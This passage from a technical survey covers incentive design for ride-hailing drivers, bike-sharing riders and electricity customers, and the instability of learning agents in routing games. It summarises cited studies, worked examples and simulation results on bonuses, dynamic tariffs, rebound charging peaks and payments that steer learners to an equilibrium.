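*Driver Surge Maps* also starts from the value of an extra driver, but recalculates it as drivers move. Xu and colleagues, who include a researcher at Lyft, assume that each driver picks a nearby zone or stops working, partly at random, with better-paid options more likely. Drivers who are offline or working for a competitor may also respond. The method begins with a map of bonuses, predicts where drivers will go, matches them to passengers, and uses the value of one more driver in each zone to adjust the bonuses.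 It also calculates this value for slightly different bonuses, because the value can change abruptly. Solving for 150 zones takes about 20 seconds, fast enough for bonuses that change every two minutes.

In a simulated city with half as many drivers as requests, the platform's profit after paying the bonuses was as follows.

| Bonus budget | Requests served | Profit | Extra profit per extra unit of budget |
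|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.6% | 10,804 | |
| 300 | 54.5% | 13,367 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 57.7% | 14,183 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 15,190 | 2.0 |
| 1,200 | 64.0% | 15,360 | 0.9 |

Bonuses helped most when drivers were scarce. With a budget of 500, they raised profit by 62% when there was one driver for every five requests, but by 13% when there were more drivers than requests. One reason is that the platform also pays the bonus to drivers who would have found a passenger there anyway. If a zone already has 10 such drivers and a $1 bonus attracts one more, the platform pays $11, so the extra match has to be worth more than $11. With two such drivers, the match has to be worth more than $3.

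A platform never knows exactly how drivers will respond. Xu and colleagues therefore gave their method response parameters that were wrong by up to 50% and measured profit under the correct ones. The average loss of profit was at most 3.25% and the worst was 7.6%, both small compared with the gain from offering bonuses. However, they changed only the sizes of the parameters, and real drivers may respond in ways that the model leaves out, such as ignoring the map after a few disappointing trips.

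They also limited how much the bonus could differ between neighbouring zones. With half as many drivers as requests, a limit of 2 gave a gain of 32.0%, and a tight limit of 0.5 still gave 28.6%. A platform can therefore avoid sharp borders, where a driver could miss a large bonus by one street, and still keep most of the gain.

### Paying the fleet instead of the driver

If one company directs many drivers, a planner can pay the company, which can cost less than paying each driver. Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky (2023), in *Incentive Systems for Fleets of New Mobility Services*, give an example in which 20 drivers all take a 25-minute road, but the network as a whole would do better if 15 of them took a 30-minute road instead. If time is worth $1 a minute, paying 15 separate drivers for 5 extra minutes each costs $75. But once they switch, the first road takes only 20 minutes, so the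 five drivers who stay on it save a total of 25 minutes. A company that employs all 20 drivers therefore loses only 50 minutes overall, and the planner has to pay it only $50.

These payments cover only the delay that drivers expect. In the example, the extra traffic raises the second road's time to 35 minutes, so the 15 drivers actually lose 10 minutes each. Covering that would cost $150 for separate drivers and $125 for the company, so paying the company would save a sixth instead of a third. In simulations with Los Angeles traffic data, payments to organisations cut total travel time by up to 6.9% and were up to eight times as cost-effective as payments to individual drivers.

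### Discounts for shared bikes

Shared bikes and cars also collect in the wrong places, but they have no drivers to pay, so the operator can offer riders a discount for picking up a vehicle in a zone that has plenty. Tihanyi and Belgioioso (2026), in *Incentive-based Fleet Rebalancing in Vehicle-Sharing Systems via Equilibrium-Constrained Optimal Control*, choose these discounts for a whole day at once, using data from Helsinki's city bikes.

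Their model divides the city into 46 zones and the day into 96 quarter-hours. In each period, a rider either takes a bike from one of the zones or gives up, and the choice is partly random. Without a discount, a rider will walk about 100 metres before giving up becomes the better choice. A full discount extends that distance by 500 metres. If a rider's own zone has no bikes and the only other option is a zone 604 metres away, the average distance between neighbouring zones, she almost never goes there without a discount. She goes about 11% of the time with an 80% discount and about 48% of the time with a free ride. Small discounts therefore have hardly any effect at this distance.

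Riders also compete for the same bikes. When a zone has too few, the model adds a hidden penalty for picking one up there, just large enough that the number of riders taking bikes matches the number available. Earlier methods that predicted each rider's choice separately could attract more riders to a zone than it had bikes. The equilibrium in one period determines which bikes are left for the next. The method simulates the day forwards, then works backwards through all 96 equilibria to find the whole-day hypergradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to every discount.

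The researchers tested it on a public holiday with about twice the usual number of trips, against three simpler rules.

| Discounts | Riders who gave up | Total discounts offered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 645 | 0 |
| Full discount wherever a zone has at least 10 bikes | 377 | 1,647 |
| In proportion to a zone's spare bikes | 337 | 2,690 |
| Optimised one period at a time | 262 | 1,389 |
| Optimised over the whole day | 246 | 1,280 |

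Planning the whole day kept 16 more riders than optimising one period at a time, and spent 8% less on discounts. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting how riders compete, which both methods do, rather than from looking ahead. Over ten days, the full method reduced the number of riders who gave up by 62% to 99%, with the largest reduction on a quiet Sunday.

The last column adds up the discount rates posted in every zone and period, whether or not anyone used them, so it is not the operator's cost. A total of 1,280 is an average discount of 29% all day across the city. Riders who would have taken a bike in a discounted zone anyway also get the lower price, so the real cost could be high for about 400 extra trips. The researchers assumed perfect demand forecasts. They based riders' willingness to walk on earlier surveys and their own assumptions, not on how Helsinki's riders respond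 to discounts. An operator would need to measure that response first, because at these distances a small error in how far people will walk changes how many take the offer.

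## Pricing electricity to flatten demand

Households respond to electricity prices mostly by changing when they use power, whereas taxi drivers and bike riders respond to incentives by changing where they go. An electric car plugged in at six in the evening usually needs less than an hour of charging and may stay plugged in until morning, so its owner loses little if it charges at three in the morning instead. This flexibility is valuable to a utility, which must size its transformers and cables for the highest load of the year.

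Software increasingly decides when to use electricity. A charger or home battery can look up tomorrow's prices and automatically pick the cheapest hour every night. If every charger on a street receives the same prices, they all pick the same hour, so prices meant to remove one peak in demand create another.

### A new peak at night

Suppose 100 homes each have to put 2 kWh into a car, at either 18:00 or 23:00. Everything else in the homes uses 300 kWh in the earlier hour and 200 kWh in the later one. On a flat price, everyone charges on getting home, so the loads are 500 and 200 kWh. If the utility makes power slightly cheaper at 23:00, everyone charges then, and the loads become 300 and 400 kWh. The peak falls by 100 kWh but moves to 23:00, and it is still a third higher than the 300 kWh peak without the cars. The peak is lowest when 75 homes charge in the later hour, which makes the load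 350 kWh in both.

No pair of prices reliably produces that split. All 100 homes wait if 23:00 is cheaper by any amount, and none wait if it is more expensive. If the prices are equal, 75 homes could wait, but none of them has a reason to. A small margin can decide one indifferent taxi driver's choice, but here it shifts all 100 homes together.

When people set their own timers, it is easier to design a discount that shifts only some homes. If the nuisance of waiting until 23:00 is worth between 0 and 20 cents, spread evenly over the 100 homes, a discount of 15 cents attracts the 75 homes where the nuisance is smallest. Automation removes the nuisance, so the homes no longer differ in the way that let the discount shift some and not others.

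*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how electric cars that respond to prices affect local grids. Almost all the studies found a new peak, and most found that it was at least double either the old peak or the peak that uncontrolled charging would cause. In a simulation of a South Australian network with a cheap period starting at 1 a.m., 34 of 56 transformers overloaded when every household had an electric car and used the tariff, compared with 5 on a flat price.

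### Ways to divide the homes

The utility can stagger its prices by offering the late discount to only 75 of the 100 homes. Demand is then exactly 350 kWh in each hour, but the utility has to know how many homes should get the discount, and it probably has to rotate the groups so that the same 25 homes do not always miss out. Staggered start times prevented the overloads in the South Australian simulation.

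It can also have each charger randomly choose when to start, with a 75% chance of waiting until 23:00. The number of homes that wait then varies by about four either way, and the higher of the two loads averages about 357 kWh. However, if the price is lower at 23:00, every owner whose charger picked 18:00 would save money by overriding it. Randomising works better within one long cheap period, where all start times cost the same. In a US simulation that Hirth reviewed, cars that started charging as soon as the cheap period began raised the local peak by 20%, while random start times lowered it by 5%.

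A load-dependent price rises with the total load in each hour, much as a congestion toll rises with traffic. Homes gain by moving their charging to the hour with the lower load, so they stop moving when the load is 350 in both hours, and the utility doesn't have to work out that 75 is the right number. But homes need to know the price before they start charging. If the utility sets tomorrow's prices from today's loads, everyone charges at 18:00 one day and 23:00 the next, indefinitely, like the drivers whose toll always equals yesterday's externality.

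| Scheme | Load at 18:00 | Load at 23:00 | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | 500 | 200 | Nothing |
| Lower late price for everyone | 300 | 400 | Nothing |
| Lower late price for 75 homes | 350 | 350 | The right number of homes |
| Random start times | About 350 | About 350 | Owners who do not override the charger |
| Price that depends on load | 350 | 350 | A good prediction of the homes' response |

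### When charging raises the price

Wholesale electricity prices already depend on load, because dearer power stations run when demand is high. Yet of the 38 simulations in Hirth's review, 34 held prices fixed however many cars charged. Hirth tested how much this matters by simulating 100 German homes that share a transformer, half of them with a price-optimised car. The cars have 11 kW chargers and can sell power back to the grid. The wholesale price, in euros per MWh, is

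0.0018 · R³ + ε,

where R is the national demand, in gigawatts, that wind and solar do not meet, adjusted for trade and storage, and ε is a fixed term for each hour. Leaving ε aside, the price is 49 euros when R is 30. If cars across the country add 10 gigawatts in that hour, it rises to 115. The hour is no longer cheap, so the cars spread their charging over more of the night.

The local peak rose by 260% when prices stayed at their 2025 values whatever the cars did, but by only 5% when prices responded to the cars. The peak here is the average load in the highest 1% of hours, and both figures exclude the 18% that the cars add to total consumption. Including that increase, the 5% rise becomes about 25%. Hirth (2026) calculated in *The overlooked price feedback* that with home batteries instead of cars, the peak rose by 83% under fixed prices and fell by 6% under responsive ones.

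The national price limits a street's peak demand only if the rest of the country resembles that street. When the national fleet was a quarter as large but the street kept the same number of cars, the peak rose by 78% even with responsive prices. The peak rose by 41% when Hirth used measured household loads from Zurich, which have a sharper evening peak than the synthetic ones.

The simulations also assume that electricity retailers predict the response correctly and that households carry out the predicted schedule, so the 5% is probably close to the best that responsive prices can do on an average German street. Hirth points out in the battery paper that a published price cannot guarantee the predicted response when several hours are equally cheap for a large fleet of identical batteries, which is the same problem as with the 75 homes. The problem disappears if the retailer controls the batteries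 itself, under a contract that gives the owner a discount.

### Indifference sets

In *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*, Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026) design prices for automated homes. They describe each household by its indifference set, which contains every 24-hour schedule of electricity use that meets the household's needs. For a car that needs 2 kWh by morning, the set contains every way of dividing 2 kWh among the hours when the car is plugged in. For an air conditioner, it contains every schedule that keeps the house within the owner's chosen temperature range, so cooling the house in the early afternoon, when solar power is plentiful, is as good as cooling it at 6 p.m.

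The model is a Stackelberg game. The grid operator announces 24 hourly prices, p, and each home's energy management system then picks the cheapest schedule in its set:

qᵢ(p) minimises p · q over all schedules q in Rᵢ.

Here Rᵢ is home i's indifference set, and p · q is its bill. The operator wants the prices that minimise ρ(Σᵢ qᵢ(p) − Q⁰), where Q⁰ is the renewable power supply in each hour and ρ measures the strain that the remaining demand puts on the grid, for example by its peak.

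The theory comes from Mehrabi, Karaduman and Wager's *Optimal Mechanisms for Demand Response* (2024). They argue that people can easily state an acceptable temperature range, but hardly anyone could say how much each degree is worth to them at each hour. Because that range does not depend on prices, doubling every price would not change anyone's schedule of electricity use. A regulator can therefore scale all prices up or down to raise the revenue it wants. The model leaves out people who would use less when power is expensive.

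Choosing p is a bilevel problem, but with very many households it becomes much simpler. The best price is the one that maximises

H(p) − p · q₀,

where H(p) is the average household's lowest possible bill and q₀ is the renewable supply per household. The search covers a set of allowed prices that depends on ρ. If ρ is the peak, the allowed prices are non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1.

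The 100 homes show how this works. There is no renewable supply, so let the price be x at 18:00 and 1 − x at 23:00. The total bill is

300x + 200(1 − x) + 200 · min(x, 1 − x),

because the cars charge in the cheaper hour. This is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 350, exactly the lowest possible peak. The bill is a weighted average of the loads in the two hours, so it can never exceed the higher of them. Homes that minimise their bills therefore never pay more than the peak of the best plan, and at the best price they pay exactly that.

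But x = 1/2 is a flat price, and under a flat price all 100 homes may charge at 18:00. The price is right for the calculated split but does not produce it. A designer needs homes that differ, so that a small price change moves only a few of them.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested how many homes are needed for prices to limit peak demand as well as direct control of every device. Each simulated home could use all its power in one period or all of it in another, needing a different amount in each case, or mix the two options. They drew the two amounts at random for each home. With 10 homes, the peak under the best prices was 17% higher than under direct control. With 100 homes, there was no visible gap. They also proved that the gap vanishes as the number of homes grows.

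### Learning prices from the meter

The operator can use the same formula to improve its prices. If the price at 18:00 rises slightly, a home's lowest bill rises at a rate equal to its use at 18:00, because the home was already on its cheapest schedule and gains almost nothing by rearranging it. The slope of the objective with respect to each hour's price is the average use in that hour minus the renewable supply. The operator can read this from the meters. It doesn't need to know the homes' preferences or work out how their use changes with the price, which is the part of a hypergradient that takes the most computation.

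Earlier versions of the method learned one price list for all days. Shang and colleagues let the list depend on the weather, because a low midday price is useful on a sunny day and harmful on an overcast one.

1. The evening before, the operator collects hourly forecasts of temperature and solar radiation.
2. A neural network turns the forecasts into weights that add up to 1, one for each of a small number of standard price lists.
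3. The operator announces the weighted average of those lists. If the midday price is 4 on the sunny list and 10 on the overcast one, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, it charges 5.8.
4. After the homes have responded, the operator subtracts the renewable supply from their average use in each hour. It uses the result to adjust the standard lists and the network.

Step 3 uses averaging because prices outside the allowed set would no longer match the operator's goal. An average of allowed lists is always allowed, so the operator only has to correct the standard lists.

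This rule would not flatten the load in the example of the 100 identical homes. Suppose the operator each day raises the relative price of whichever hour had more load, in proportion to the difference. After one day with everyone at 18:00, the loads differ by 300. They differ by only 100 when everyone is at 23:00, so it takes three such days to bring the prices level again. Over the four days, the load averages 350 in both hours, but the peak is 500 on one day and 400 on the other three. Shang and colleagues warn that homes may synchronise when there are not many of them.

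In the researchers' first test, hot days with little sun alternated with cool, sunny ones for 90 days. The weather-based method learned a separate price list for each kind of day. A version that ignored the weather learned roughly the average of the two lists and cut the peak by less. The researchers then compared their method with three other ways of keeping the prices in the allowed set, using Denver's weather from summer 2022, and only theirs cut the peak consistently.

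The largest test simulated 486 homes on a suburban network, each with automated lighting, heating, cooling and a battery, using weather from the same summer in San Francisco, Atlanta and Phoenix. The researchers measured the percentage fall in each day's highest net demand (demand minus renewable supply) compared with a flat price.

| City | Summer weather | Average cut in the peak | Shang and colleagues' explanation |
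|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | Hot and humid, often cloudy | Largest | Cooling needs are large enough to matter and leave room to shift |
| Phoenix | Very hot and sunny | In between | Homes need cooling almost all the time, so little of it can move |
| San Francisco | Mild | Smallest | Homes use little air conditioning, so there is little to move |

Peak demand was lower on the great majority of days in all three cities, including most of the days with the highest demand. Flexible demand therefore matters more than total demand, and a utility should estimate how much of its load can shift to other times before it invests in complex pricing. The comparison with a flat price does not show how much of the gain came from the weather forecasts, since a single well-chosen daily price list might have achieved part of it. The simulated homes also all had the necessary equipment and behaved exactly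 as the theory assumes.

### Paying homes to stay under a limit

An operator can also pay customers to use less electricity instead of changing the price. Pashaki, Maleki and Badiee (2026), in *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to do this for homes that share a limit of 7 kW. Each hour, the program takes in the load, the limit, and forecasts of load and wholesale prices. It sets a payment for each home per kWh of reduction, up to 95% of the wholesale price. Its reward combines the company's profit, the homes' payments and discomfort, and a penalty for any shortfall in meeting the limit. The program is a double deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward from each possible set of payments, with a second copy that changes more slowly and keeps the estimates from becoming too high. It trained on 2,500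 simulated days.

| July average | No payments | With payments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily peak | 11.89 kW | 7.60 kW | −36% |
| Mean load | 6.46 kW | 5.34 kW | −17% |
| Peak-to-average ratio | 1.84 | 1.42 | −22.82% |

These results come from 2018 data on just three homes in Austin, Texas, and from modelled responses to the payments. The average peak was still above the 7 kW limit. The mean load fell by the equivalent of about 27 kWh a day, or 9 kWh per home. Shifting demand within the day would have left the mean unchanged, so much of the gain came from using less electricity. Pashaki and colleagues, however, say that the program mainly shifted demand to other hours.

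The researchers report that no new peak replaced the old one, partly because of how they modelled the homes. When a simulated washing machine or dryer moves, the software looks for an hour with low total load and checks that the move stays within the limit. The appliances therefore coordinate, unlike separate chargers responding to a common price. Offering each home a different payment also helps to spread them out.

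The payments did not always cover the discomfort. The model gives each home a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it values money over comfort, and the main results use 0.9. At a weight of 0.5 or below, the three homes together lost more in discomfort than they received in payments. Real households would probably leave such a scheme. The company also has to estimate how much electricity each home would have used without the payment, and homes can try to inflate that estimate.

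### Trials in real homes

Field trials show that the new peaks are real. Hirth's two reviews include several trials with actual households and cars:

| Trial | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 202 car owners, randomised | Reward of 3.5 cents per kWh for home charging in fixed off-peak hours | Overloads more than doubled |
| Alberta, same trial | Managed charging, in which software schedules the cars | Overloads halved |
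| Netherlands, 600 homes with car chargers, randomised | Extra charge for use above 5 kW between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. | Charging moved to after 2 a.m., and new overloads outweighed the relief |
| Great Britain, 708 home batteries in low-income households, randomised | Cheapest power from 2 to 5 a.m. | Average use of grid power peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the old evening peak |
| Utrecht, public chargers on five local networks | Prices based on the wholesale market and on the local transformer's load | Time overloaded fell by about a fifth, from 1.6% to 1.3% |

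The researchers calculated the Alberta overloads by grouping the cars in tens and comparing each group's load with the capacity of a hypothetical transformer. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (Brylle, Andersen and Madsen, 2026) reports the measured load on a real transformer in a Danish residential area with many electric cars. The load rose as high as 50% above the transformer's rating, and 76% of the overloads came between midnight and 6 a.m., when power was cheapest. Hardly any came between 5 and 9 p.m., when the network charge was highest.

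These results look more like the simulations with fixed prices than like Hirth's 5%. Hirth's mechanism needs millions of price-responsive cars and retailers who predict how those cars will respond, and Hirth notes that today's retailers apparently don't make such predictions. The cheap hours in Alberta and Britain were also fixed in advance, so prices in those hours could not rise that night however many cars were charging.

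Managed charging did better because software could assign each car its own charging time. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) describes an earlier US pilot in which customers with time to wait often let the system schedule their cars, which delayed the end of charging by nine hours on average. The researchers caution that typical drivers may be less willing to do this than the participants were, and that the utility's savings have to exceed the cost of the metering and control equipment.

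The Utrecht operators also scheduled the cars centrally, and they capped charging in the cheapest periods to avoid a delayed peak. Even so, overload time fell by only about a fifth, whereas responsive prices removed nearly all of the new peak in the simulations.

Brylle and colleagues recommend network charges that follow each transformer's load, because signing a contract with every household would be impractical. They did not test such a charge, but their data show that car owners respond to prices. If the charge only raises the 2 a.m. price after a 2 a.m. overload, the cars may all charge at 3 a.m. instead. A utility that tries this should therefore either predict the response when it sets prices or give different homes different prices.

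## Keeping agents and incentives stable while both adapt

Chargers that always move to yesterday's cheapest hour never settle, because the next day's prices make them move again. Commuters and taxi drivers can get stuck in similar cycles, but most methods for choosing an incentive assume they don't.

Three problems can keep a system from settling where the designer wants. The agents may never reach an equilibrium, even under a fixed incentive. They may settle into a bad equilibrium when there are several. Or the incentive may change as fast as the agents do, so that each keeps reacting to the other. This happens with the toll that always equals the previous day's externality, which swings between 0 and 1. Monthly averages can hide all three problems, so a designer needs daily data.

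| Problem | What the data show | What happens if the designer freezes the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The agents never reach equilibrium | Behaviour swings from day to day around a steady average | The swings continue |
| There are several equilibria | Behaviour is steady, but it differs between simulation runs or between similar cities | Nothing changes |
| The incentive moves as fast as the agents | The incentive and the behaviour swing together, one slightly behind the other | The swings stop |

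### Two roads that never settle

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies two roads whose travel times are proportional to their traffic. The first takes αNx and the second βN(1 − x), where N is total demand, x is the share of drivers on the first road, and α + β = 1. At equilibrium, a share β takes the first road. This split also minimises total travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1 and the roads need no toll.

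The drivers learn by the multiplicative weights update, a standard learning rule. After each day, they multiply the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The slower road therefore loses drivers, and the learning rate ε determines how many. The share on the first road follows

x(n+1) = x(n) / [x(n) + (1 − x(n)) · exp(a · (x(n) − b))], where a = N · ln(1/(1 − ε)).

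Demand and the learning rate matter only through a. Doubling the demand doubles the difference in travel time between the two roads, so drivers with the same learning rate react twice as strongly.

If the share exceeds b by a small amount d one day, it exceeds b by about (1 − a · b(1 − b)) · d the next day. For two identical roads, b is 1/2 and the factor multiplying d is 1 − a/4. At a = 6 the factor is −0.5, so an excess of 5 percentage points becomes a shortfall of 2.5, then an excess of 1.25, and traffic settles. At a = 10 the factor is −1.5, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. The equilibrium is unstable whenever a is above 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for identical roads.

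| a | Share on the first road, on alternate days | Average share | Average travel time, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 22% and 78% | 50% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 14% and 86% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 12 | 7% and 93% | 50% | 1.74 |
| 20 | 0.7% and 99.3% | 50% | 1.97 |

As a grows, nearly everyone takes the same road and switches the next day. The cost approaches twice the optimum, which is the worst possible for these roads.

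The average share stays at b because the rule lowers the logarithm of x/(1 − x) by a · (x − b) each day. Traffic never gets arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%, so this logarithm cannot keep growing or shrinking, and the gaps between x and b must average out to zero. A planner who compared monthly traffic counts with the predicted equilibrium would find that they match at every value of a in the table. The waste appears only in the variance of x, because the average cost is 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b)) times the optimum.

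If the roads are not identical, enough demand always leads to chaos. Traffic can then follow cycles of any length, and there are infinitely many starting points for which the traffic patterns from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again. The average share is still exactly b.

### How general the result is

The swings waste more time when delay rises more steeply with traffic. Piliouras and colleagues proved that on two identical roads with a delay of x^p, the average travel time can approach 2^p times the optimum. The Bureau of Public Roads formula uses a fourth power, which would give a ratio of 16, but it also includes the travel time on an empty road, which makes the ratio smaller.

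Other learning rules have the same problem. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) proved that chaos occurs for a large family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. It also found games in which traffic settles into a stable equilibrium from some starting points but behaves chaotically from others. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to a large population of different kinds of learners. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) found chaos among agents who also weigh the risk of a rare disruption, such as an accident, on one of two routes. However, *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) showed that chaos can disappear when agents give less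 weight to older outcomes.

These are mathematical models, and the evidence closest to practice comes from simulations. Chotibut and colleagues cite one in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. In that simulation, multiplicative weights did not converge and did worse than simple greedy rules.

Real traffic is probably more stable than the model, in which every driver knows both travel times and updates every day. If only one driver in ten reconsidered each day, the equilibrium of the two identical roads would stay stable until a reached 80 instead of 8. Navigation software may reduce this extra stability, because it gives many drivers the same information at the same time.

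### Why the price-of-anarchy bound still holds

The smoothness argument shows that no-regret learners have an average cost of at most 4/3 of the optimum on roads where delay rises linearly with traffic. The table has costs of up to 1.97 times the optimum, but its drivers have regret, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

At a = 10, each road carries half the traffic on average, so a driver who took the same road every day would average the equilibrium travel time. Drivers who follow the learning rule take 1.5 times as long, because each day most of them are on the crowded road. Their regret is therefore 0.5 times the optimal travel time. With regret included, the smoothness bound is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 1/4) = 2 times the optimal travel time, and the actual 1.5 times is within it.

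A fixed learning rate does not guarantee that regret vanishes. The standard remedy is to use a smaller rate over a longer horizon, such as ε = 1/√T for T days. With two roads, average regret is then at most (M + 1) · √(ln 2)/√T, where M is the longest possible travel time. If M is 100 minutes, the bound guarantees an average regret below one minute only after about 7,000 days, or 19 years. Chotibut and colleagues point out that people with tiny learning rates hardly learn at all. If demand grows in proportion to the square root of the number of days, even this shrinking learning rate can leave the system chaotic forever.

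Piliouras and colleagues add that drivers could not easily find a stable learning rate. For identical roads with a delay of x^p, the rate that settles fastest is about 2^p/(p · N^p), so each driver would have to know the total demand N and the exponent p. A designer who wants to rely on the 4/3 bound should therefore first measure regret by comparing drivers' average travel times with those on the best single route.

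### Incentives that react too quickly

A toll can destabilise roads that were stable without it. Suppose the two identical roads have a = 6, so traffic settles at the optimum. The city then charges each driver the current externality, which on these roads equals the travel time. Drivers who count the toll as extra minutes now respond as if each trip took twice as long, which has the same effect as doubling a to 12. The share of drivers on each road swings between 7% and 93%, and the average travel time is 74% above the optimum.

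A constant toll would not have caused this instability, because it does not widen the cost gap between the roads when traffic shifts. A slowly changing toll is also safe. Under the externality update, traffic near the equilibrium settles if the step size is below 0.75.

As with Sandholm's tolls, fast tolls do less harm when drivers adjust gradually. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulated a network like Braess's, in which half the traffic took the middle route when it had no toll. The toll on that route rose as long as people used it and otherwise faded slowly. It could settle only at 100 times the route's share of traffic, which leaves the route almost empty. Traffic converged under three learning rules, each with its own starting point, but both traffic and tolls in this model change continuously.

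### Steering agents out of a bad equilibrium

Even agents that settle may settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them. The two drivers each earn 14 in the centre, 20 in the suburb if both go there, and 5 in the suburb alone. A driver who expects the other to go to the suburb with probability q expects to earn 5 + 15q there, which is more than 14 only if q is above 0.6. Drivers who start with a lower q learn to stay in the centre. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

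Steering means paying agents while they learn so that they settle on a chosen equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers agents who play the same game for T rounds. In each round, the designer announces payments that depend on what the agents do, and it may never charge them. The designer knows the game and knows that no agent's total regret, counting the payments, exceeds R(T), which grows more slowly than T. The designer succeeds if, as T grows, the agents play the target equilibrium in nearly every round and the average payment per round goes to zero.

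Steering requires a target that is already an equilibrium, so it can't replace a permanent toll on Pigou's roads, where the efficient split is not an equilibrium.

### Why a fixed budget is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget, however large, is sure to work. Suppose the budget is B, in units of the largest payoff in the game, and the agents' total regret may be as high as 2√T. They could then behave like this:

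1. For the first B² rounds, they play any equilibrium of the game with the payments included. This causes no regret.
2. After that, they play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the payments on offer.
3. If the payments make it worthwhile to leave the bad equilibrium, they play for that round some combination of actions that costs the designer more than 1/2 in total. Such a combination must exist, because smaller payments could not have broken the equilibrium.

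The third step can happen at most 2B times before the money runs out. The resulting regret is at most 2B, which is within the limit of 2√T because more than B² rounds have passed. With a budget of 10, these agents would play the bad equilibrium in all but 120 rounds, however long the game lasted.

Few real agents would cleverly wait for the budget to run out. Two ordinary drivers who have learned to expect each other in the suburb would probably stay there without being paid. But the proof shows that a designer who assumes only that agents have low regret must be prepared to keep paying.

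### How average payments can still vanish

Zhang and colleagues solve the problem for games in which each agent makes one choice per round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the designer pays each agent:

- nothing for any action other than its part in the target
- a small bonus α for playing its part when everyone else does too
- 1 + α for playing its part when someone else does not

The drivers' highest payoff is 20, so α = 0.05 means a bonus of 1 each if both go to the suburb, and a bonus of 21 for a driver who goes alone. The suburb is then worth 21 to a driver if the other also goes and 26 if not, compared with 14 in the centre, so each driver does better in the suburb whatever the other does. The larger bonus protects a driver against the other's absence, and the designer pays it only while one of them still goes to the centre.

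An agent that strays gives up at least α each time, so a bound on its regret also bounds how often it can stray. A larger α makes straying rarer, but the designer pays α in every round once everyone cooperates. The bounds balance when α = √e, where e = 4nR(T)/T and n is the number of agents. The agents then miss the target in at most a fraction √e of rounds, and the average payment to each is at most 2√e. The table shows these bounds for two agents with R(T) = √T.

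| Rounds | Bonus α | Rounds off target, at most | Average payment per agent, at most | Total payment per agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.09 | 9% | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 3% | 0.06 | 5.7 million |

The average payment falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, and the total payment keeps growing. If a round lasts 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about 100 days and a million take more than 28 years. These are worst-case bounds, and ordinary learners may need much less time and money.

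Steering is harder when agents make several decisions in a row and the designer sees only what happened, not what they would have done in other situations. Some important situations may rarely come up, so payments tied to them have to be large to influence agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on individual payments allows steering in every game of this kind. If the largest payment may grow as T^(1/8), steering is possible, but the average payment and the distance from the target shrink only as T^(−1/8).

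### Agents whose learning rule is uncertain

A regret bound covers many kinds of agent, but it may not describe people well, because they tend to rely on recent experience instead of their whole history. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and current rewards. The designer has a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct, and a simulator for each. The designer can't reset real agents, so it has to learn which rule they follow while it steers them.

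The designer uses the simulators to choose a payment plan that does well on average over the listed rules, judged by how close the agents end up to the goal and how much they are paid. The plan depends on what the agents have done so far. If the list is short, the designer can summarise this history as the probability of each rule. For example, suppose agents' learning rates vary from step to step around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the designer initially thinks both means are equally likely. Observing a rate of 1.0 once raises the probability of the higher mean from 50% to 62%, and observing it ten times raises it to over 99%.

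The researchers tested these two learning rates in a stag hunt with 500 steps. A run succeeded if the agents finished within 0.01 of the best outcome.

| Payment plan | Success if the true mean is 0.7 | Cost | Success if the true mean is 1.0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Learns which is true | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

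A designer who overestimates how fast the agents learn pays too little and usually misses the target, while one who underestimates it hits the target but pays 46% too much. The adaptive plan avoids most of the missed targets and most of the overspending. If missing the target is worse than overspending, a designer who can't adapt should probably assume the agents learn slowly.

In a second experiment with ten agents, some were greedy and slowed their learning when payments were high, so that they would be paid for longer. There were 59,049 possible combinations of agent types, too many for the designer to track a probability for each. The designer therefore spent the first 30 steps identifying the agents and the rest steering them. It could not detect the greedy agents with small payments, because they behaved normally until payments passed a threshold. With test payments chosen to tell the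 agents apart, it identified nearly all of them within 30 steps, whereas random test payments took more than 300. A platform could run similar tests on a fleet operator that it suspects of holding back its response to payments.

Both experiments assume that the true learning rule is on the designer's list and that the designer knows the agents' payoffs.

### Steering when payoffs are unknown

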